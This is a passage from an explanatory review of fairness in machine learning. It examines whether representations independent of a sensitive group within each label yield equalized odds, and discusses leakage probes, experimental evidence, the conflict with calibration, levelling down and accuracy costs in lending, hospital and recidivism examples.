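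A faulty label can be treated as a case of task transfer, with the recorded label as Y and the true label as Y′. Equalized odds then holds for the true label if Z is independent of A given both labels and, among people with the same true condition, recording errors are equally common in both groups. In the hospital example, the records are correct for 100% of ill patients in group 0 and 60% in group 1. The transfer formula gives a gap in true positive rates of 0.40 × 0.60 = 24 points, the difference between 80% and 56%. If the doctors had missed 40 cases in each group, both true positive rates would be 56%, so the classifier would satisfy equalized odds but be less accurate for ill patients in group 0.

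### Wrong or missing group membership

Mistakes in A are less harmful if they are completely random. Suppose each person's recorded group is wrong with probability p, regardless of anything else about the person. Then

P(recorded group is 1 | Z, Y) = p + (1 − 2p) × P(A = 1 | Z, Y).

If Z is exactly independent of the recorded group given Y, the left side doesn't vary with Z. Unless p is one half, the right side can't vary with Z either, so Z is also independent of the true group given Y.

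When independence is only approximate, however, random errors in the recorded groups hide part of the gap between them. Each recorded group contains some members of the other, which makes the two look more alike. If the groups are equally large within a label and a fraction p of the records are wrong, the measured gap is 1 − 2p times the true one. With 27% of records wrong, a measured gap of 5 points means a true gap of about 11. With 38% wrong, it means about 20.

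Some organisations add such mistakes on purpose to protect privacy. In *When Fairness Meets Privacy*, Chen, Liang and colleagues (2023) randomly flipped the recorded groups in the Adult and COMPAS datasets and trained models against an adversary. The gaps in demographic parity and equal opportunity grew as they flipped more records. They propose using a small number of correct group records to estimate and correct the rest, and report that this makes predictions fairer.

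Mistakes that depend on the person are more dangerous. If a bank guesses group membership from postcodes, it will misclassify people who live in areas where their group is rare, and these people may also differ from the rest of their group in income or employment. Independence from the guessed group is then weak evidence of independence from the true group. If A is missing in a new population, the bank cannot compare the groups there. Asiaee and Aryan's method estimates error rates without new labels, but it still requires A.

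The guarantee also covers only the groups that A distinguishes. In the branch example, Z equals 1 for 90% of salaried repayers and 50% of self-employed ones, and equalized odds across A does not limit that gap. Measuring several attributes separately isn't enough either. Suppose repayers divide equally into white men, white women, black men and black women, and a bank approves all the white men and black women but none of the others. It approves 50% of repayers of each sex and each race, so it satisfies equal opportunity for sex and for race even though it rejects every white woman and black man who would repay.

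## Do more independent representations give fairer predictions in experiments?

No trained encoder reaches exact independence, so developers usually rely on the looser assumption that predictions get fairer as the representation reveals less about people's groups. Some experiments support this assumption and others contradict it. Much of the disagreement arises because some researchers measured this leakage among people who share a label, while others measured it among everyone.

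### A fair network that reveals everything

Shen, Han and colleagues (2022) challenged the idea in *Does Representational Fairness Imply Empirical Fairness?* They compared an untreated network with seven fairness methods on the two tasks Han and colleagues used: classifying the sentiment of tweets and identifying occupations from biographies. The sensitive attribute was race for the tweets and gender for the biographies.

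Leakage here is how accurately a probe, a small neural network, predicted race or gender from the last hidden layer. As in the study by Han and colleagues, a fairness score of 100 means no gap in true positive rates. All figures are averages over five runs.

| Method | Tweets: fairness | Tweets: leakage | Biographies: fairness | Biographies: leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 61.2 | 87.9 | 85.1 | 98.0 |
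| Nullspace projection | 85.6 | 86.7 | 88.6 | 97.6 |
| Three adversaries | 90.4 | 78.8 | 90.6 | 88.6 |
| Gate (adds the group to the representation) | 90.1 | 100.0 | 90.4 | 100.0 |
| FairBatch (changes how often training uses each group) | 90.6 | 88.4 | 89.5 | 98.0 |
| Loss balancing between groups | 90.1 | 85.7 | 88.4 | 97.2 |
| Contrastive, ignoring the label | 88.1 | 54.2 | 84.3 | 76.3 |
| Contrastive, within each label | 84.1 | 80.1 | 85.2 | 84.9 |

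The two contrastive methods were new. Both pull together the representations of people with the same label and push apart those of people from the same group, so that the groups mix. One method does the pushing regardless of label, while the other does it separately within each label and is meant to produce class-conditional independence.

Gate gives the network the author's group, so its representation reveals the group perfectly, yet its predictions were among the fairest on both tasks. The contrastive method that doesn't use the label produced the representations that revealed the least about the group on both tasks, but its predictions on biographies were slightly less fair than those of the untreated network.

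Shen and colleagues also calculated the correlation between low leakage and fairness. They fitted a normal distribution to each method's five runs and drew 20,000 samples from each of five families of methods. The correlation was 0.072 on tweets and −0.222 on biographies, and they concluded that the two were not meaningfully related.

Those samples make the result look more precise than it is, because there are still only eight methods. Treating each method as one observation gives rough 95% intervals of −0.67 to 0.74 for tweets and −0.80 to 0.57 for biographies. Both intervals are wide enough to include a strong relation in either direction.

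The result also depends on which methods are compared. A year earlier, *Contrastive Learning for Fair Representations* (Shen, Han and colleagues, 2021) compared only methods that try to hide the group. On the same tweet dataset, the representation with the least leakage (55.8%) also had the smallest gap in true positive rates (13.9 points), and the untreated representation had the most leakage (85.8%) and the largest gap (40.2 points). The later study added Gate, FairBatch and loss balancing, which make predictions fairer without trying to hide the group.

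### What the leakage figures mean

The theorem allows a fair classifier to use a representation that reveals the group, so Gate doesn't contradict it. A counterexample would need a representation that is independent of the group within each label but still gives a classifier unequal error rates.

None of the eight biography representations comes close to being independent of gender given occupation. By the paper's counts of men and women in each occupation, always guessing the occupation's more common gender would be right for 161,399 of the 257,478 training biographies, or 62.7%. If Z is independent of gender given occupation, it can't reveal more about gender than the occupation does, so no probe could beat 62.7% on biographies with that mix, but the lowest leakage in the table is 76.3%.

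*Diverse Adversaries for Mitigating Bias in Training* (2021), an earlier paper on the same kind of tweets, counts any above-chance accuracy in predicting the group as leakage. This is too strict whenever the label itself helps predict the group.

The tweets are a harder case because Shen and colleagues deliberately skewed the training data. Happy tweets in African American English and sad tweets in Standard American English each make up 40% of it, and the other two combinations make up 10% each, so one can predict race from sentiment alone with 80% accuracy. In the development and test data, all four combinations are equally common, so sentiment does not help predict race.

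This changes what the 80.1% leakage of the contrastive method that works within each label means. A representation perfectly independent of the sensitive attribute given the label could show almost that much leakage on the skewed tweets, but it would show 50% on the balanced tweets, where 80.1% would mean that the method had failed.

Shen and colleagues don't state which tweets they used to score the probes, but the balanced ones are much more likely. In the 2021 study, they trained linear probes on the training tweets, scored them on the test tweets, and got 85.8% for the untreated network, which is close to the 84.8% that a linear probe got in the 2022 study.

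The 54.2% figure is stronger evidence. That representation allowed a classifier to predict sentiment with 75.8% accuracy. On the skewed tweets, a probe could simply guess African American English whenever the predicted sentiment was happy. If the classifier were equally accurate for all four combinations, this rule would be right for

0.8 × 75.8% + 0.2 × 24.2% = 65.5%

of the tweets. Even if the classifier's errors were distributed in the least helpful way that its fairness score allows, the rule would still be right for almost 60%. A trained probe should have found something this simple, so a score of 54.2% makes sense only on the balanced tweets.

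On balanced data, the probe's accuracy is the average of its balanced accuracies among happy and sad tweets. A score of 80.1% therefore means that some classifier built on the representation would have a gap of at least 60 points for at least one of the two sentiments. The representation is far from the class-conditional independence that the method was designed to achieve.

The contrastive method's representations may also be less independent of race than its 54.2% leakage suggests. If its probe was also trained on the skewed tweets, it probably learned to use sentiment as a clue to race, which doesn't help on the balanced tweets. A probe trained separately on happy and sad tweets might have predicted race more accurately.

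Nullspace projection on tweets shows that the single leakage score can be misleading. The method trained 300 linear classifiers to predict race, each on tweets with only one sentiment, and so removed linear signals about race within each label. The probe's accuracy at predicting race fell only from 87.9% to 86.7%, because the probe was a neural network and could still use nonlinear signals. But the fairness score rose from 61.2 to 85.6, because the final sentiment classifier was linear and the removed signals were the ones it could most easily use.

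### Changing only the kind of independence

A better experiment keeps the method fixed and changes only whether it aims for marginal or class-conditional independence. Parikh and colleagues did this in September 2026, using normalizing flows on five tabular datasets and two tasks from CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays. The tabular experiments took 1,800 training runs and varied the strength of the constraint, the size of the model, the input features and the base rates. The X-ray experiments took another 60 runs and also included other methods.

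After training, the researchers froze each representation and tried to predict the group from it with logistic regression, boosted decision trees and three neural networks. The table shows equalized-odds gaps, averaged over three runs, after they removed half the positive examples from the group with the lower base rate. The flow results use the strongest setting.

| Task | No treatment | Marginal | Class-conditional |
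|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (high income) | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.08 |
| Dutch census (high-level occupation) | 0.05 | 0.31 | 0.03 |
| Communities and Crime (high rate of violent crime) | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Taiwan credit (default next month) | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.01 |
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| X-rays: edema (fluid in the lungs) | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| X-rays: cardiomegaly (enlarged heart) | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

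Class-conditional alignment had the smallest gap on six of the seven tasks. Marginal alignment widened the gap on four, as expected given the conflict between demographic parity and equalized odds.

Communities and Crime is the exception. Each of its 1,994 rows describes a place, and the two groups are places with a Black population share above or below the median. One group had fewer than 80 rows with a positive label left for training. The class-conditional gap of 0.28 has a standard deviation of 0.16 across the three runs, so it is very weak evidence either way. With the standard cutoff of 0.5 instead of one tuned to separate the labels, the gap was 0.25 with class-conditional alignment and 0.27 without treatment.

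The next table gives the AUROC of the best probe for each representation.

| Task | Everyone: none / marginal / class-conditional | Within labels: none / marginal / class-conditional |
|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.93 / 0.58 / 0.62 | 0.99 / 0.85 / 0.55 |
| Dutch census | 0.77 / 0.52 / 0.68 | 0.77 / 0.79 / 0.56 |
| Communities and Crime | 0.79 / 0.55 / 0.74 | 0.66 / 0.73 / 0.57 |
| Taiwan credit | 0.63 / 0.52 / 0.54 | 0.62 / 0.69 / 0.53 |
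| COMPAS | 0.68 / 0.56 / 0.56 | 0.65 / 0.63 / 0.54 |
| Edema | 0.98 / 0.62 / 0.60 | 0.98 / 0.63 / 0.59 |
| Cardiomegaly | 0.98 / 0.64 / 0.62 | 0.98 / 0.65 / 0.62 |

In all 14 comparisons between a treated representation and an untreated one, leakage among everyone fell, but the equalized-odds gap rose in five of them. Leakage within labels moved in the same direction as the gap in 12 of the 14, although a few of those changes were small. So more independent representations tended to give fairer predictions in these experiments, as long as "more independent" means more independent within each label.

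The size of the gap is much harder to predict than its direction. On the Dutch data, the untreated and marginally aligned representations leaked the sensitive attribute about equally within labels (0.77 and 0.79), but their gaps were 0.05 and 0.31. On the untreated X-rays, a within-label AUROC of 0.98 means that some classifier would have a gap of at least 80 points, but the edema classifier's gap was only 10 points.

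### How far to trust these results

The results of individual runs, listed in an appendix to the paper, are less favourable to class-conditional alignment. On Adult the gaps are 0.41, 0.41 and 0.48, larger than with no treatment. On the Dutch and Taiwan data they are 0.06 to 0.08, about the same as with no treatment. For their main results, Parikh and colleagues chose the features and model size that gave the lowest leakage, so the appendix may describe other settings.

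If so, success depends heavily on those choices. But even the appendix figures for Adult fit the theory, because the runs that failed to produce fair predictions had also failed to align the representations. Their within-label AUROC was between 0.78 and 0.83, far above the 0.55 in the main results.

Small samples may also hide failures. When Parikh and colleagues removed three quarters of the high-earning women from Adult, the class-conditional gap was 0.20, but the probes' AUROC was only 0.55. If that were the best possible AUROC, no classifier could have a gap above 0.10. Either the probes missed information about sex, or the measured gap was inflated by chance, since only about 90 high-earning women would have remained in the test set.

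### Why marginal alignment sometimes helped

Marginal alignment narrowed the gap on COMPAS and both X-ray tasks. With a medium-strength constraint, it reduced the gap to 0.02 for edema and 0.01 for cardiomegaly, about as small as with the strongest class-conditional alignment. A stronger constraint raised the gap to 0.05 on both X-ray tasks.

The formula for the selection gap suggests a reason. Among the edema test images, the base rates differ by about 10 points. For a classifier whose true positive rate is about 50 points above its false positive rate, equalized odds implies a selection gap of

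0.10 × 0.50 = 0.05.

The untreated classifier's selection gap between the sexes was 0.15, more than the disease could justify. Marginal alignment pushes this gap towards zero. When the gap was 0.07, the classifier was close to equalized odds. At the strongest setting, the gap was 0.01, and the sexes' error rates had moved apart again.

This may explain some of the earlier successes of methods that ignore the label. Parikh and colleagues suspect that these methods helped because they failed to remove all the information about the group. A developer who wants equalized odds could still use marginal alignment this way, but would have to measure error rates to find the right strength, which might differ for another classifier.

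### Equal averages and changing base rates

Parikh and colleagues also tested whether matching average scores within each label is enough. On the Dutch data, they penalised the classifier for any difference between the groups' average scores among people with the same label. A strong penalty removed that difference, but the equalized-odds gap rose from 0.055 to about 0.08 because the scores were still spread differently in the two groups. When they instead matched the whole distribution of scores within each label, the gap fell to 0.024.

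In another test, models were trained on data in which both groups had the same base rate, then frozen and evaluated on data in which the groups' base rates differed by increasing amounts. With class-conditional alignment, the equalized-odds gap stayed small, going from 0.05 to 0.03. With marginal alignment, the selection gap grew from 0.02 to 0.19, so demographic parity no longer held.

That agrees with the proof that a change in base rates doesn't harm class-conditional independence. However, the researchers changed the base rates by deleting examples, which leaves the mix of people within each combination of group and label largely unchanged. The test therefore satisfied the proof's main assumption by design. It doesn't show whether that mix would also stay stable when base rates change at a real bank or hospital.

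### Fair predictions don't prove independence

Adversarial training gave very different results on the X-rays. Parikh and colleagues tried eight strengths and five random seeds, but probes could still recover the patient's sex, with a within-label AUROC of 0.92 to 0.96 in the tabulated results. The equalized-odds gaps were 0.03 to 0.04 when the adversary did not receive the label and 0.07 to 0.08 when it did.

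The gaps were smaller when the adversary worked without the label. But neither version produced the independence it was meant to produce, so the comparison is only weak evidence about which kind of independence is better. Parikh and colleagues add that gaps can shrink just because a model gets worse at diagnosis.

Recommender systems also show the difference between what a representation contains and how a model uses it. Vassøy, Kille and Langseth (2026), in *Exploring How Fair Model Representations Relate to Fair Recommendations*, trained models on artificial data and on ratings from about 6,000 users of the film site MovieLens. They then compared how well they could predict a user's gender or age group from the model's representation and from its list of 40 recommended films.

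Methods that hid these attributes in the representation made the recommendations more alike across groups. But on MovieLens, the recommendations became almost uninformative about gender and age while the representations could still be used to predict them with an AUROC of about 0.6. Two models with equally revealing representations could also differ in how much their recommendations varied between groups. Vassøy and colleagues conclude that leakage from the representation is at best an upper limit on leakage from the recommendations.

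One likely reason is that a model may ignore part of its representation, so that two users get the same films even though a probe can tell them apart. Another is that the probes for recommendations may have been too weak. In toy examples, the neural network probe often failed to find a pattern that a simple average would have revealed. The study concerns whether groups get similar recommendations, which is closer to demographic parity than to equalized odds, but the same reasoning applies among users with the same label.

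Cabello, Jørgensen and Søgaard (2023), in *On the Independence of Association Bias and Empirical Fairness in Language Models*, measured how strongly 13 models associate "he" and "she" with various occupations. They compared this with how well each model predicted the words that men and women chose to fill gaps in sentences, and found no consistent relation. The result concerns these associations, not whether representations are independent of gender given the label. It is also weak evidence by itself, because the study covers only 13 models and reports only the signs of the correlations.

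In their thought experiment, people in the south often use "northern" as an insult. If a developer makes a sentiment classifier treat the word as neutral, the classifier will misread more of what southerners write without getting any better at reading what northerners write. The theorem concerns whether a model's representation of a text reveals the author's group, which is separate from how the model represents words about a group.

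### What would be a fair test?

Exact independence within labels provably gives equalized odds. Experiments can test whether real encoders get close enough to exact independence for the guarantee to be useful to a credit bureau that doesn't control its customers' classifiers.

Shen and colleagues judged each representation mainly by the classifier trained with it. For that classifier alone, hiding the group has no obvious advantage. FairBatch had the highest fairness score on tweets, though its leakage of 88.4% was higher than the untreated network's. Hiding the group should help when someone else trains a new classifier on the frozen representation. For example, a bank that received Gate's representation could work out everyone's group from it and use that to discriminate.

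A proper test would therefore freeze the encoder and train many new classifiers on its output, some for accuracy and some to produce the largest possible gap. It would also try several cutoffs, because the guarantee covers all of them. On Adult, marginal alignment had a gap of 0.40 at the tuned cutoff but only 0.06 at the ordinary cutoff of 0.5, where it predicted very few high incomes. Class-conditional alignment had a gap of 0.08 at the tuned cutoff and also 0.06 at 0.5, so testing only at 0.5 would have shown no difference in gap between the two methods.

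The probes need to work within each label and on people the encoder has never seen. Vassøy and colleagues think some published claims of perfect removal arose because researchers tested on users from the training data, whose attributes the model had learned to hide individually. Other researchers may have used a probe that overfitted and did no better than chance on new users.

Several kinds of probe are also needed. In a smaller study of edema, Parikh and colleagues tried 51 configurations of various methods, with one training run each. After LEACE, a probe could still predict sex with an AUROC of 0.96, the same as from the untreated representation. Another method, which adds randomness to the representation, passed when the probe saw one output per patient but failed when the probe could combine several. A network that gave every patient the same output also passed, so the test must also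 check that the representation is still useful.

The main experiments by Parikh and colleagues come closest to such a test, because a probe that predicts the group among examples with the same label can also serve as an unfair classifier. For the class-conditional representations, the best probes reached an AUROC of 0.53 on the Taiwan data and 0.62 for cardiomegaly. Some classifier would therefore have a gap of at least 3 points on the Taiwan data and 13 points for cardiomegaly, although the classifiers that the researchers trained had gaps of only about 1 point on each.

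## What does the condition cost?

When base rates differ, class-conditional independence avoids the errors that demographic parity forces a lender to make. But the same score, if built on such a representation, will correspond to different repayment probabilities in different groups, and predictions from the representation are usually somewhat less accurate.

### The conflict with calibration

In the example, the base rates of repayment are 60% in group 0 and 30% in group 1, and Z equals 1 for 80% of repayers and 20% of defaulters. Among people with Z = 1, 86% would repay in group 0 but only 63% in group 1. Among people with Z = 0, 27% would repay in group 0 and 10% in group 1. A loan officer who treats Z = 1 as a 77% chance of repayment, the average over both groups, is too pessimistic about group 0 and too optimistic about group 1. The score therefore fails calibration by group, which requires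 that among people given the same score, the share who repay equals that score in every group.

Bayes' rule shows that no other way of scoring Z would help:

odds of repaying in group a, given Z = z = π_a / (1 − π_a) × P(Z = z | Y = 1) / P(Z = z | Y = 0).

Under class-conditional independence, the last ratio is the same in both groups. The odds before observing Z are 1.5 in group 0 and 0.43 in group 1, so at every value of Z the odds are 3.5 times as high in group 0. The conflict disappears only if the base rates are equal or if Z determines the label, which makes the odds zero or infinite.

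Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, give a short proof that needs only equal average scores within each label. Suppose repayers average m₁ and defaulters m₀ in both groups. Calibration makes each group's average score equal to its base rate, so

π_a = π_a m₁ + (1 − π_a) m₀.

Subtracting one group's equation from the other's gives π₀ − π₁ = (π₀ − π₁)(m₁ − m₀). If the base rates differ, m₁ − m₀ must be 1, so every repayer scores 1 and every defaulter scores 0. Even linear erasure within each label, which equalizes only averages, therefore conflicts with calibration.

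The same subtraction gives the size of the conflict for an imperfect score. If a calibrated score averages 60 points higher among group 1's repayers than among its defaulters, the two groups' average scores must differ by at least 0.30 × 0.40 = 0.12, or 12 points, among repayers, among defaulters, or both.

This conflict was central to the 2016 dispute over COMPAS, a risk score used in American courts. As Smola and Smola recount, the news organisation ProPublica found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were labelled high risk nearly twice as often as white defendants who did not reoffend. Northpointe, the developer, replied that its scores were calibrated. Both claims could be true because the base rates differed between the two groups.

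### Calibrated scores with equal error rates at one cutoff

Reich and Vijaykumar (2020), in *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness*, avoid the conflict by requiring the score to be calibrated and only the decisions at a known cutoff to have equal error rates. They prove that a yes/no rule can come from a calibrated score with cutoff c exactly when, in each group, at least a share c of approved applicants and less than a share c of refused applicants would repay.

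The running example meets this condition for some cutoffs. People with Z = 1 get a score of 86% in group 0 and 63% in group 1, and everyone else gets 27% in group 0 and 10% in group 1. These scores are calibrated by construction. A bank with a cutoff of 50% approves exactly the people with Z = 1, which satisfies equalized odds.

A bank with a cutoff of 70% would refuse everyone in group 1, just as it did when it could see A. No other calibrated score based on Z and A would help. For at least 70% of the approved applicants in group 1 to repay, the true positive rate would have to be at least 5.4 times the false positive rate, and the highest ratio possible with Z is 4. The bank could therefore equalize its error rates only by refusing everyone. Reich and Vijaykumar stress that more informative data widens the range of cutoffs that work.

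A credit bureau also couldn't safely release these scores to an untrusted bank. The four values identify everyone's group, so the bank could approve all of group 0 by accepting only scores of 86% and 27%. Class-conditional independence protects people from every decision rule, not only the predictable one that the compromise covers.

Equalizing error rates for a single decision rule seems to work well. Reich and Vijaykumar adjusted COMPAS scores from Broward County, Florida, so that the "high risk" label had equal error rates across race while the scores stayed calibrated. They also simulated a lender using survey data on whether people could pay their rent, mortgage and utilities, and equalized only the true positive rates between people with more and less education. This raised the lender's loss by about 3%, and also requiring calibration did not raise it further. Deleting the sensitive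 features instead raised the loss by 14% and left the true positive rates unequal.

### Real differences among people with the same label

A yes/no label can group together people who differ in ways that matter. Suppose 100 patients in each of two groups have a disease. The disease is severe in 25 of the patients in group 0 and 50 of those in group 1. A classifier detects 90% of severe cases and 50% of mild ones, whatever the patient's group. Its true positive rate is 60% in group 0 and 70% in group 1, so it violates equalized odds even though it treats equally ill patients alike.

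The hospital could equalize the rates at 60% by detecting only 70% of the severe cases in group 1. Severely ill patients in group 1 would then be more likely to go undetected than those in group 0. Or it could equalize the rates at 70% by detecting 63% of the mild cases in group 0, which would probably cause more false alarms.

Parikh and colleagues point out that class-conditional independence imposes the same choice on the representation. Z must have the same distribution among the sick in both groups, so it cannot record severity accurately. An encoder can leave severity out or give patients of different severity the same Z depending on their group. If it marks 25% of the sick in each group as severe, for example, at least half of group 1's severe cases will look mild in Z.

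A finer label that distinguishes healthy, mild and severe would solve this particular problem. The classifier above would then satisfy the condition for sick patients, because its detection rates match within each level of severity. But the hospital would need severity records and enough patients at each level to train and audit the encoder.

### Networks that infer the group

Making groups equal can require treating similar people differently, and a network can do that without taking group membership as an input. Lohaus, Kleindessner and colleagues (2022), in *Are Two Heads the Same as One?*, trained networks on the CelebA photographs with a penalty for unequal selection rates. They tested 72 pairs of target and sensitive attributes, such as "attractive" and sex, at twelve penalty strengths each. In 71 of the pairs, a linear probe on the last layer tended to predict the sensitive attribute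 more accurately as the penalty grew, reaching 98% accuracy for "attractive" and sex.

To see whether the networks used this information, Lohaus and colleagues trained another network with two outputs, one for the target and one for the group. A weighted sum of these outputs matched a fair network's decisions about as well as a copy of that network retrained from a new random start. They then replaced each person's group output with the median for the other group. This changed about 30% of the decisions for the fairest networks predicting "attractive", while retraining changed roughly 7%.

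They argue that such networks are likely to be unlawful in many settings in the United States, where a 1991 amendment to employment law forbids different cutoff scores by race or sex. They add that the result doesn't apply to every fairness method or dataset. When a network that predicted "smiling" became only slightly fairer, few decisions changed.

The experiments concern demographic parity, and Lohaus and colleagues don't expect the same result from fair representation methods, whose last layer is supposed to hide the group. They leave open whether earlier layers infer it. Whenever the groups' features differ within a label, as in the severity example, inferring A in earlier layers could help an encoder make its output independent of A given the label.

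### When equal error rates are attainable

Suppose a bank has a 0-or-1 signal S that is more informative about one group, perhaps because the other has shorter credit histories. In group 0, S equals 1 for 90% of repayers and 10% of defaulters, while in group 1 it equals 1 for 70% of repayers and 30% of defaulters. In each group the bank can follow S, do the opposite, approve everyone or approve no one. The groups have the same error rates only if the bank approves everyone in both groups or no one in either.

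Tang and Zhang (2022), in *Attainability and Optimality*, derive the general condition for deterministic classifiers to satisfy equalized odds. For each label, the feature values that lead to approval must have the same total probability in every group. This condition holds automatically if the features are independent of A given Y and the classifier ignores A, but otherwise it is restrictive.

Random decisions make equalized odds much easier to attain. If the bank follows S in group 1 but reverses a randomly chosen quarter of its decisions in group 0, the rates become 70% and 30% in both groups. Tang and Zhang prove that if a yes/no predictor is informative in every group, such an adjustment can make it satisfy equalized odds and still be informative. If nothing predicted repayment in group 1, any rule that satisfied equalized odds would make decisions unrelated to repayment in both groups.

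The encoder can do the randomisation instead. If it flips S for a random quarter of group 0 and releases the result as Z, then Z is independent of A given Y, and every deterministic classifier on Z satisfies equalized odds. The bank no longer needs to know A or randomise its decisions, but two identical applicants in group 0 may still get different decisions.

### Levelling down

In this example, accuracy falls from 90% to 70% in group 0 and stays at 70% in group 1. Philosophers call this levelling down, or making the better-off worse off for the sake of equality without helping anyone else. Tang and Zhang note that a predictor adjusted in this way performs no better than the original did in its weakest group, and often performs worse.

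The same limit applies to representations. If Z has the same distribution in both groups within each label, it is equally informative about Y in both, so group 1's data limit how informative Z can be in group 0.

Smola and Smola found this pattern in two sets of income data and in COMPAS. They measured how informative a decision is by the true positive rate minus the false positive rate, and calculated the best value compatible with exactly equal error rates. In all 30 combinations of dataset and random split, this value equalled the best that cutoffs on the score could achieve in the harder-to-predict group alone. Exact equality therefore left that group's best value unchanged and lowered only the other group's.

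Parikh and colleagues cite Brent Mittelstadt, Sandra Wachter and Chris Russell on this risk, who objected in 2023 that harming one group satisfies fairness measures defined purely as equality just as well as helping the other does. Many people who object to unequal error rates want the worse-served group to be served better, and a gap of zero between those rates doesn't show that this has happened.

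Levelling down can be avoided. In the lending simulation by Reich and Vijaykumar, equalizing true positive rates raised the rate for less educated people from 66% to 73% and lowered it for more educated people from 80% to 73%. Better data can help one group without harming the other. If the bank with the signal S collected fuller credit histories for group 1, it might reach 90% and 10% in both groups.

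### How much accuracy does a fair representation lose?

In theory, most of the loss in accuracy comes from the fairness criterion rather than from building it into a representation. Agarwal and Deshpande prove in *On the Power of Randomization in Fair Classification and Representation* that the best classifier on a fair representation can be as accurate as the best fair classifier on the original data if the encoder may use A and randomise.

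For equal false positive rates, their construction works as follows:

1. Rank the people in each group by their chance of repaying.
2. Cut both rankings into slices, so that the first slice contains the same share of each group's defaulters, and so does every later slice. This may mean splitting people with identical data at random.
3. Release only the number of each person's slice as Z.

If each slice contains the same share of defaulters from both groups, a bank approves the same share of each group's defaulters whichever slices it chooses. The best fair classifier approves applicants from the top of each group's ranking, so the bank can reproduce it from the slice numbers. Defining the slices by repayers instead of defaulters gives equal opportunity.

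The slices usually can't contain equal shares of repayers and of defaulters at once, and Agarwal and Deshpande do not cover equalized odds. But a single bank can let Z be the decision of the most accurate classifier that satisfies equalized odds. Z is independent of A given Y, and the bank loses nothing by using it. Z may not suit anyone else, because a bank with different costs would want a different classifier.

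These results assume that the encoder's designer knows the full data distribution. Trained encoders learn from samples, but the loss in performance can still be small. When Parikh and colleagues removed half the positive cases from the group with the lower base rate, class-conditional alignment lowered the AUROC for the main task by at most 0.03 on all seven tasks. Marginal alignment lowered it by 0.07 to 0.19 on the five tabular tasks. However, neither method achieved exact independence, which might lower the AUROC further.

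*Separation-Utility Pareto Frontier* helps explain why removing the last of a predictor's unfairness can greatly reduce its usefulness. The paper measures a prediction's usefulness by the information it carries about Y, and its unfairness by the information it carries about A once Y is known. It proves that if a developer may choose at random between predictors and reveal which one was used, the best achievable trade-off curve is concave. Each further reduction in unfairness of the same size therefore lowers usefulness by at least as much as the one before. On a dataset of about 45,000 bank records, predictions with a very small amount of unfairness were almost as useful as unconstrained ones, but usefulness fell steeply as unfairness approached zero.

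A credit bureau that wants to protect people from every possible classifier may have to keep removing information about A within each label even where this reduces accuracy most steeply, because even a little remaining information can allow a large gap in error rates. A bank concerned only with its own classifier could stop before that point.

The same paper identifies a case in which satisfying equalized odds loses exactly the information that A adds about Y. If the input is already independent of A given Y, and each label occurs in every group, no predictor that satisfies equalized odds can be more informative about Y than the best predictor that ignores A. In the example with base rates of 60% and 30%, the signal alone carries 0.28 bits about repayment, and the signal and group together carry 0.32. Ignoring A would not change the decisions of a bank with a 50% cutoff, but it would lead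 a bank with a 70% cutoff to lend to 380 people in group 1 at an expected loss.

### Constraining one classifier instead

A developer who controls the final classifier can use a weaker condition than class-conditional independence. As Parikh and colleagues note, equalized odds at a chosen cutoff requires only that the groups' true positive rates and false positive rates match, not their whole distributions. If the groups' curves of true positive rate against false positive rate cross at the point a bank would choose anyway, that bank can satisfy equalized odds without losing accuracy. But a representation for banks with many different cutoffs has to stay at or below the lower curve everywhere, so banks that would choose other points lose accuracy.

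The two main ways to constrain a single classifier are to add a fairness constraint during training and to adjust the finished predictor. Tang and Zhang prove that the best classifier constrained during training is at least as accurate as one obtained by adjusting finished yes/no decisions, because those decisions discard information about the applicant. The advantage disappears if the adjustment starts from the best possible risk score.

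In Smola and Smola's experiments, random group-specific cutoffs came close to the best achievable trade-off, while most of the fair-representation encoders fell well short of it. Those encoders aimed to match the groups regardless of label, so these results are only indirect evidence about class-conditional methods. Lohaus and colleagues also say that fair-representation methods typically lose more accuracy, because guaranteeing fairness for every later classifier is harder.

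Adjusting only the classifier leaves later users unprotected. On CelebA, *Separation-Utility Pareto Frontier* reports that several methods looked competitive once their predicted probabilities were converted to yes/no decisions, although the probabilities still depended on the group. A second bank that received those probabilities could choose another cutoff and produce a large gap between groups. For a bank that makes its own decisions, is allowed to use A and can monitor the results, adjusting the classifier is usually the better choice. A bureau that sells data to banks it doesn't trust has a much stronger reason to enforce class-conditional independence.

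### Is equalized odds worth pursuing?

The case for equalized odds is strongest when mistakes do serious harm and the labels are reliable. A defendant who would not reoffend has good reason to object if people of his race are wrongly labelled high risk more often than others. The criterion also gives decision-makers an incentive to collect better data. Hardt and colleagues argued that it shifts the burden of poor predictions from disadvantaged groups to the decision-maker, who can respond by improving accuracy.

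The case is weaker when a positive decision can cause harm. In the lending simulation, equalizing the true positive rates also raised the false positive rate for less educated people. Among those in this group who would fail to pay their bills, the share who got loans rose from 26% to 34%. Full equalized odds would have required equal false positive rates too, but wouldn't have limited how high they could be.

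Tang and Zhang assume that the recorded labels are unbiased, and they separate that assumption from the fairness of the prediction. If a music school assessed every applicant consistently but by an unreasonable standard, equal error rates measured against that standard would not make it reasonable. They also recommend criteria that go beyond group averages when individual decisions have high stakes. Randomizing decisions can equalize two groups' error rates, but some applicants are then refused by chance.
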